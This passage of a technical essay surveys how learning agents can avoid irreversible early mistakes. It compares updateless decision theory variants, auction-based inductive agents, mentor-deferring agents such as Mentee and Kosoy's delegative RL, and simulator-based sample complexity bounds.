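The damage from a bad early policy depends on how long the agent must keep to it. In the discussion of *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, argues that one can't separate deciding well from learning what the world is like. An agent can't learn from observation that a predictor rewards it for what it would have done in a case that never arose. But if the agent can make commitments in advance, it can test whether making them brings rewards.

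Demski objects that such an agent might make stupid commitments before it knows enough and "screw itself up forever". Kosoy answers that commitments should expire after a finite time. This limits the direct harm from a foolish commitment, but it doesn't reverse persistent effects. An agent in the first-choice example that commits to L for ten rounds can choose freely again in round 11, but by then R is worthless. Kosoy acknowledges that an agent can still ruin itself if there are traps, and treats this as a separate problem.

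The two also discuss letting the agent choose the time limit itself. Demski finds the same weakness in this as in the choice of $f$. Beyond some point, a larger limit or a slower $f$ makes the agent worse off, so a theory of rational choice ought to determine how much delay is right. If more delay were always better, each agent could pick the most it could manage.

Kosoy also prefers to measure how well an agent does in the limit as its discount factor approaches 1, rather than at later and later times with the factor held fixed. She notes that an agent that cares mostly about the next thousand years gains little from succeeding a million years from now. A bad first action still matters in her limit, because an agent that enters Leike's hell in round 1 gets a discounted total of 0 from round 2 on at every discount factor.

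A strong form of updateless decision theory avoids separate commitments by choosing everything at once. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, compare two versions. Let $u$ be the agent's total payoff, $p$ its prior and $\pi^*$ its own policy. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, for the situation $o$ that the agent is in, while UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy:

$$\text{UDT 1.0: } \pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_p[u \mid \pi^*(o)=a], \qquad \text{UDT 1.1: } \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_p[u \mid \pi^*=\pi].$$

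UDT 1.1 and UDT 1.0 can differ in a game where someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. Green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and one of each earns nothing. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 may press red if it expects its other choice to be red. If it gives probability $q$ to the other choice being green, the expected payoff is $10q$ for green and $5(1-q)$ for red, so it presses green only when $q$ is above 1/3.

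The first-choice example has the same structure if the later versions of the agent all act alike and can't see what the first one did. R followed by R gives a reward of 1 per round, L followed by L gives 0.5, and a mismatch gives 0. An agent that chooses one action at a time would open with R only if it thought there was more than a 1/3 chance that its later versions would play R. So counting all the later rewards isn't enough to make the agent open with R, because it also has to think its later versions are likely enough to play R.

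UDT 1.1 handles early decisions well in theory, but Demski and colleagues consider it unrealistic because no powerful agent could work out its response to every possible situation in one calculation. With two actions and 40 situations, there are more than a trillion policies. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoffs depend only on its behavior. For UDT 1.0, they have to add an assumption that rules out coordination failures like the one with the buttons. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, and try to replace it with more detailed ones.

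### How far back, and for how long?

An updateless agent also needs a starting point. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about how far back an agent should look for commitments it would have made. The strongest view is that it should look back as far as possible, even to before it existed. Demski's post on policy selection gives an example that requires this. A creator runs an agent only if the agent will predictably plant flowers, which is bad for the agent but not as bad as never existing. To plant the flowers, the agent must select its policy before working out whether it exists.

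An agent that chooses from such an early prior has very little information and no later chance to correct that prior. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* notes that even an ordinary Bayesian with sufficiently mistaken beliefs may never discover the mistake. The post suggests that reasonable priors will reach agreement in practice, but that this is no reassurance for updateless agents, because they keep giving weight to worlds that their observations have ruled out.

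*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* concedes that any broad prior includes worlds with heavens and hells, and that these worlds can dominate the choice of policy. Updateless agents also face what the post calls lizard worlds, where lizards reward agents for updating. The author thinks agents that update have ways to deal with heavens and hells, but that these methods don't help an updateless agent with the lizards.

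One principle in the post, Eventual Learning, is a compromise. The agent chooses updatelessly in each round, but its prior includes its observations up to some earlier time, which moves forward without limit. If that time were always half the agent's age, an agent in round 1,000 would use its beliefs from round 500. It would still pay when asked about a coin that landed in round 900, but would treat a coin from round 400 as settled. The agent would eventually drop any false belief that observation can correct.

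However, Eventual Learning is itself a limit-based criterion. It allows any finite delay before the agent takes its observations into account, and in round 1 the agent has none. An agent that satisfies it can still enter a trap because of its original prior.

### Can competing hypotheses replace the prior?

Oesterheld and colleagues do not use a prior over worlds. Their boundedly rational inductive agents have to test hypotheses that promise high payoffs. Such an agent can be built by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder determines the action, pays its bid and receives the actual payoff. All hypotheses also get a small allowance, so one that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again.

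Initial assumptions still matter, because the allowances act somewhat like a prior. In one of the paper's examples, the $i$th hypothesis on a list receives an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends a safe action and correctly promises 0.5, while another recommends a different action and correctly promises 1. The better hypothesis can't win until its wealth exceeds 0.5, which takes 4 rounds if it is second on the list, 51 if it is third, and about $3 \times 10^{21}$ if it is tenth. The guarantee about the limit holds in each case.

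The agent has even less basis for its first action. In the paper's construction, every hypothesis starts with no wealth, so every first-round bid is zero and an arbitrary tie-break picks the winner. If the first action has a lasting effect, the tie-break determines how much reward the agent can get from then on.

Later choices can also have persistent effects, and may even change which decision problems the agent will face. The theory leaves these effects out by design, since it concerns only the current round's payoff. A footnote in the paper mentions, but doesn't develop, a possible solution using a combinatorial auction, where bidders compete for packages of items. Hypotheses could bid for several decisions together and accept a lower payoff in one round for the sake of later rounds. This might help with a decisive choice in round 100, when the hypotheses would have wealth and a record,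 but in round 1 bids for packages would also tie at zero.

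## Can outside help or practice protect the first actions?

An agent whose beliefs give it no basis for choosing its first action may be able to get information elsewhere. Someone who knows the environment could choose for it, or it could practise in a simulator, where a wrong action has no lasting effect. An agent that asked a good mentor about every action would be safe, but it would never learn to act alone. Much of the research on asking for help is therefore about when an agent should ask.

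### Handing exploration to a mentor

After proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. In each round, it either lets a mentor choose the action or takes the action that maximises its expected discounted reward under its current beliefs. It starts with a prior over all computable environments and another over possible mentor strategies, which must include the mentor's real one.

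The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Let $t$ be the number of rounds completed so far, and let $G_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ rounds ago, to gain from $m$ rounds under the mentor's control. It defers with probability

$$\beta = \sum_{m\geq 1} w_m \sum_{k} \min\left(\frac{\eta\,G_{m,k}}{m},\; 1\right), \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}.$$

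Here $k$ runs from 0 to $m-1$, or to $t$ if that is smaller, and the constant $\eta$ controls how readily Mentee defers. The formula includes estimates from recent rounds, so Mentee has some chance of completing a long stretch of mentoring once it starts one.

Cohen and colleagues prove two results for discounting that doesn't make the agent look further and further ahead. With probability 1, $\beta$ goes to zero, and

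$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\;\bigl[V^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t})\bigr] \;\geq\; 0.$$

As with Inq, Mentee's chance of exploring goes to zero because its initial uncertainty is finite. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's strategy would earn, and it changes its own plan if that plan is doing worse than the mentor's strategy would.

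This guarantee compares Mentee's value with the mentor's from Mentee's actual history onward. If Mentee enters Leike's hell in round 1, it still satisfies the guarantee, because the mentor would also earn 0 from there. The deferral formula doesn't rule this out. In round 1 there are no earlier estimates, so only the terms with $k=0$ remain, and their weights add up to $\pi^2/6 - 1$, about 0.645. Mentee therefore has at least a 35 per cent chance of choosing its first action by its own prior. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could still lead it to destruction when it acts on its own beliefs.

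A 2020 experiment tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid. Some cells, at least five moves from the start, held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell also had a 0.2 chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it earned more than the mentor and the three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which explored until they fell into traps.

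Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor picked at random from some set of directions. This assumption allows $15^{100}$ possible strategies, but it seems to describe the real mentor exactly, which made the test easier. The experiment doesn't show how Mentee would perform with a mentor whose behaviour it couldn't represent.

### An advisor who avoids traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already proved a guarantee, for a narrower class of problems, that compares the agent with the best strategy from the first round onward. The environment is one of $N$ known Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows how much reward each state gives. In any round the agent can act for itself or delegate to an advisor, whose action it then sees.

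The advisor must be what Kosoy calls $\varepsilon$-sane, which requires two things in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the best long-run average still attainable.
- With probability greater than $\varepsilon$, the advisor takes an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent.

Each of the agent's $N$ hypotheses describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent divides its life into intervals. At the start of each one, it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best strategy under that hypothesis. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, the agent delegates to the advisor if there is any remaining hypothesis under which the advisor would never take that action.

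Suppose the agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, L leads to heaven and R to hell, and under the second, the reverse. Each action leads to hell under one of the hypotheses, so the agent has to delegate its first action. A sane advisor would never play the action that leads to hell, so if the advisor plays R, the agent can rule out the first hypothesis and needs no more help.

Kosoy measures regret as the shortfall in discounted reward from round 1, scaled so that earning 1 forever is worth 1. For a discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the regret is less than

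$$C\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Here $C$ is an unspecified constant, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar{t}$ measures how bad a non-fatal mistake can be. With high probability, the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $1-\gamma$ is one in 100 million, $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ is 0.01 and $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ is 100.

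The other factors can be large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar{t}=1$, the expression multiplying $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ is about 86 times $C$. Even if $C$ were 1, the bound at that discount factor would be 0.86, while the worst possible regret is 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require $1-\gamma$ to be about two trillionths.

Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor, because it uses the advisor to learn which actions are safe and works out for itself which of them is best. If every action is safe, an advisor who acts at random is sane for small enough $\varepsilon$, and an agent that always delegated to this advisor would do no better than chance.

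### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's method needs a finite list of hypotheses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid this by having the agent ask for help when its situation is unlike any in which it has already asked. They describe each situation, or input, by $n$ numbers. The payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding it altogether is the product of the payoffs, and the regret is

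$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{mentor's action}) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{agent's action}),$$

where $x_t$ is the input in round $t$ and $\mu_t$ is the payoff function. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The main assumption, local generalisation, is that if the mentor would take some action for an input $x'$, then taking that action for $x$ reduces the payoff by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption isn't enough by itself. If the agent asks the mentor for help in a vanishing fraction of rounds, its regret can approach 1, the worst possible value, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

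The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and $L = 1$, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round by only about 0.000025 on average, but after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000.

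The mentor's strategy must therefore also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate strategy and asks the mentor at random times to update the weights. It also asks before taking an action if its current input is too far from every earlier input where it asked and the mentor chose that action. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent's regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and it asks on the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ times.

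With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, these figures are 0.01 and 100,000. The agent makes around 100 mistakes, all on familiar inputs, where each raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0001. The amount by which the agent's total chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's therefore shrinks as $T$ grows, as does the average per round.

But the formula evaluates the mentor on the inputs that the agent encountered. If an early action led the agent to more dangerous inputs, the mentor would face the same inputs, so this regret wouldn't include that damage.

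### Matching the mentor from the start

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap. It defines regret as the mentor's total expected reward minus the agent's when each acts for $T$ rounds from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the regret is $T-1$. The set of states can be infinite, and some states may be impossible to leave. Local generalisation now also applies to the probabilities of moving between states.

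The agent asks the mentor about any state too far from those where it has already asked. Before round 1 it has asked nowhere, so it always asks about its first action. If the mentor chooses well, this protects the first action better than Mentee's formula does.

Later actions matter too, because they may carry a small chance of leaving the mentor's path, which can affect every round that follows. The proof adds up these chances. If they total at most $\delta$, the agent's regret is at most $(T+1)\delta$, since each departure could lose the agent up to one point in every later round. $\delta$ must shrink as $T$ grows, not just stay bounded, and the method for avoiding catastrophe ensures that it does.

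The resulting regret and the number of requests are both at most of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With $n=1$ and a million rounds, this is about 32,000, or 0.032 per round. With $n=10$ it is about 0.53 per round, and getting down to 0.1 would take $10^{22}$ rounds. The mentor has to answer questions across the whole space of states, which grows very quickly with its dimension. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent in environments where the agent can recover from every error. So, as far as the exponent goes, asking for help removes the need for recoverability without slowing the agent's learning.

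The agent must know $T$ in advance, because $T$ determines how similar two states must be before the agent acts alone. Plaut and colleagues suggest removing this requirement with the standard trick of restarting the algorithm for periods that double in length, but that doesn't seem to work here. With $n=1$, the permitted values of $\delta$ for periods of 1, 2, 4 and 8 rounds are proportional to 1, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.59. Their sum approaches about 6.3 instead of zero, so the bound on regret grows in proportion to $T$. The short early periods allow too much risk, and later caution can't undo a fatal mistake. Kosoy's algorithm must also be set up for a particular discount factor.

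### Practice in a simulator

A simulator lets an agent try any action in any state and see a sample of what might happen next, without acting in the real environment. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) works out how much of this practice is enough in multichain processes, where the long-run average reward depends on the starting state.

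In their example, the agent starts in a state with two actions. The tempting action gives a reward of 1 per round for an average of $T$ rounds and then leads to a state that gives 0 forever. The modest action leads to a state that gives 0.5 forever, so it has the better long-run average. If $T$ is 1,000, an agent that tries the tempting action 1,000 times in the simulator has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing the bad transition, and with 10,000 tries the chance rises to about 99.995 per cent. In the real environment, the agent would see this transition only when it was already stuck with a reward of 0 forever.

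Zurek and Chen's method samples every combination of state and action the same number of times, estimates the transition probabilities from those samples, and finds the best strategy for a discounted version of the estimated process. The discount factor must be close enough to 1. In the example, even an agent that knew all the probabilities would choose the tempting action at any factor below about 0.999.

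Two quantities determine how many samples the method needs. $B$ is an upper limit on the average time that any strategy spends in states it will eventually leave for good, and $H$ is the largest difference in bias between starting states under the best strategy. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a total number of samples of order

$$\frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, up to logarithmic factors, to find with high probability a strategy whose long-run average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best from every starting state. For 8 states, 4 actions, $B+H = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 3.2 million samples before constants. Zurek and Chen prove a matching lower bound, so no method can do much better on every such problem.

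This guarantee fully protects the first action, because the agent finishes learning through practice before round 1. It compares the agent with the best strategy from the start.

However, the agent must know an upper bound on $B+H$ before it practises, and it can't always get a useful one from the simulator. For any number of samples, Zurek and Chen construct two processes that the agent can't reliably tell apart with that many samples, although $H$ is 1 in one and as large as we like in the other. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) gives a method that works without prior knowledge of $H$, but leaves multichain processes to future work.

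### How much must the helper know?

These methods give the following guarantees, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Method | Standard of comparison | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee | The mentor, from the agent's current position | At least the mentor's value in the limit |
| Kosoy's delegation | The best strategy, from the start | Scaled regret of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ |
| Avoiding catastrophe (2024) | The mentor, on the inputs the agent meets | Extra risk of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ |
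| Irreversible dynamics (2025) | The mentor, from the start | Regret of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Practice in a simulator | The best strategy, from every starting state | Within $\varepsilon$ after about $SA(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$ samples |

A mentor need only be safe, not optimal, which is the usual reply to the objection that these methods only move the problem to the mentor or the simulator. In the first-choice example, an advisor could choose R first and then toss a coin to choose L or R in every later round. This advisor averages only 0.5 but is sane for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, so Kosoy's agent can approach an average of 1 as its discount factor approaches 1.

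An advisor who always plays L also averages 0.5, but isn't sane, because opening with L rules out an average of 1. A sane advisor can be careless about every choice except the one that fixes all later payoffs, where being safe in Kosoy's sense means being optimal in the long run. The reply therefore works for reversible actions but not for the first action here.

The 2025 method by Plaut and colleagues guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor always plays L, the guarantee still holds, but the agent would average about 0.5 and repeat the mentor's neglect of the first action. A mentor with a small risk of catastrophe causes a similar problem. If that risk is one in a million per round, the mentor has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million rounds, and an agent that matches this is hardly safe. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest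 that avoiding a high-stakes application may be better if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions without recognising the danger, just because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. Such a mentor could protect an agent better than one who intervenes only on seeing a threat. The agent still has to know when to ask for help, though. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure exactly how similar two situations are. If a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray were far more dangerous than a 3 mm one, the measure would have to treat the two as very different.

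A simulator also has to be right about rare permanent effects. Suppose the simulator in Zurek and Chen's example left out the 1-in-1,000 chance of moving to the bad state. That error of 0.001 in a single probability would lead the agent to choose the tempting action and end up with a long-run average of 0 instead of 0.5. More practice in the simulator would only make the agent more confident. Kosoy also points out that simulations don't reflect every detail of the physical world.

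Cohen and colleagues suggest a different kind of help by comparing the agent to a child. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from almost any mistake, and exploring might break an arm but not a neck. The parents need to know which mistakes would be permanent, but not which action is best, and the child can learn the rest by trial and error.

Kosoy argues that for any task a person can already do, the knowledge needed to avoid traps exists, and the challenge is to transfer it to the agent. This is a good argument for surgery or operating expensive machinery, but it doesn't help if nobody knows what the first action will do. In Leike's environment, an advisor who didn't know which action led to heaven could only guess, so the agent couldn't rely on the advisor to be sane.
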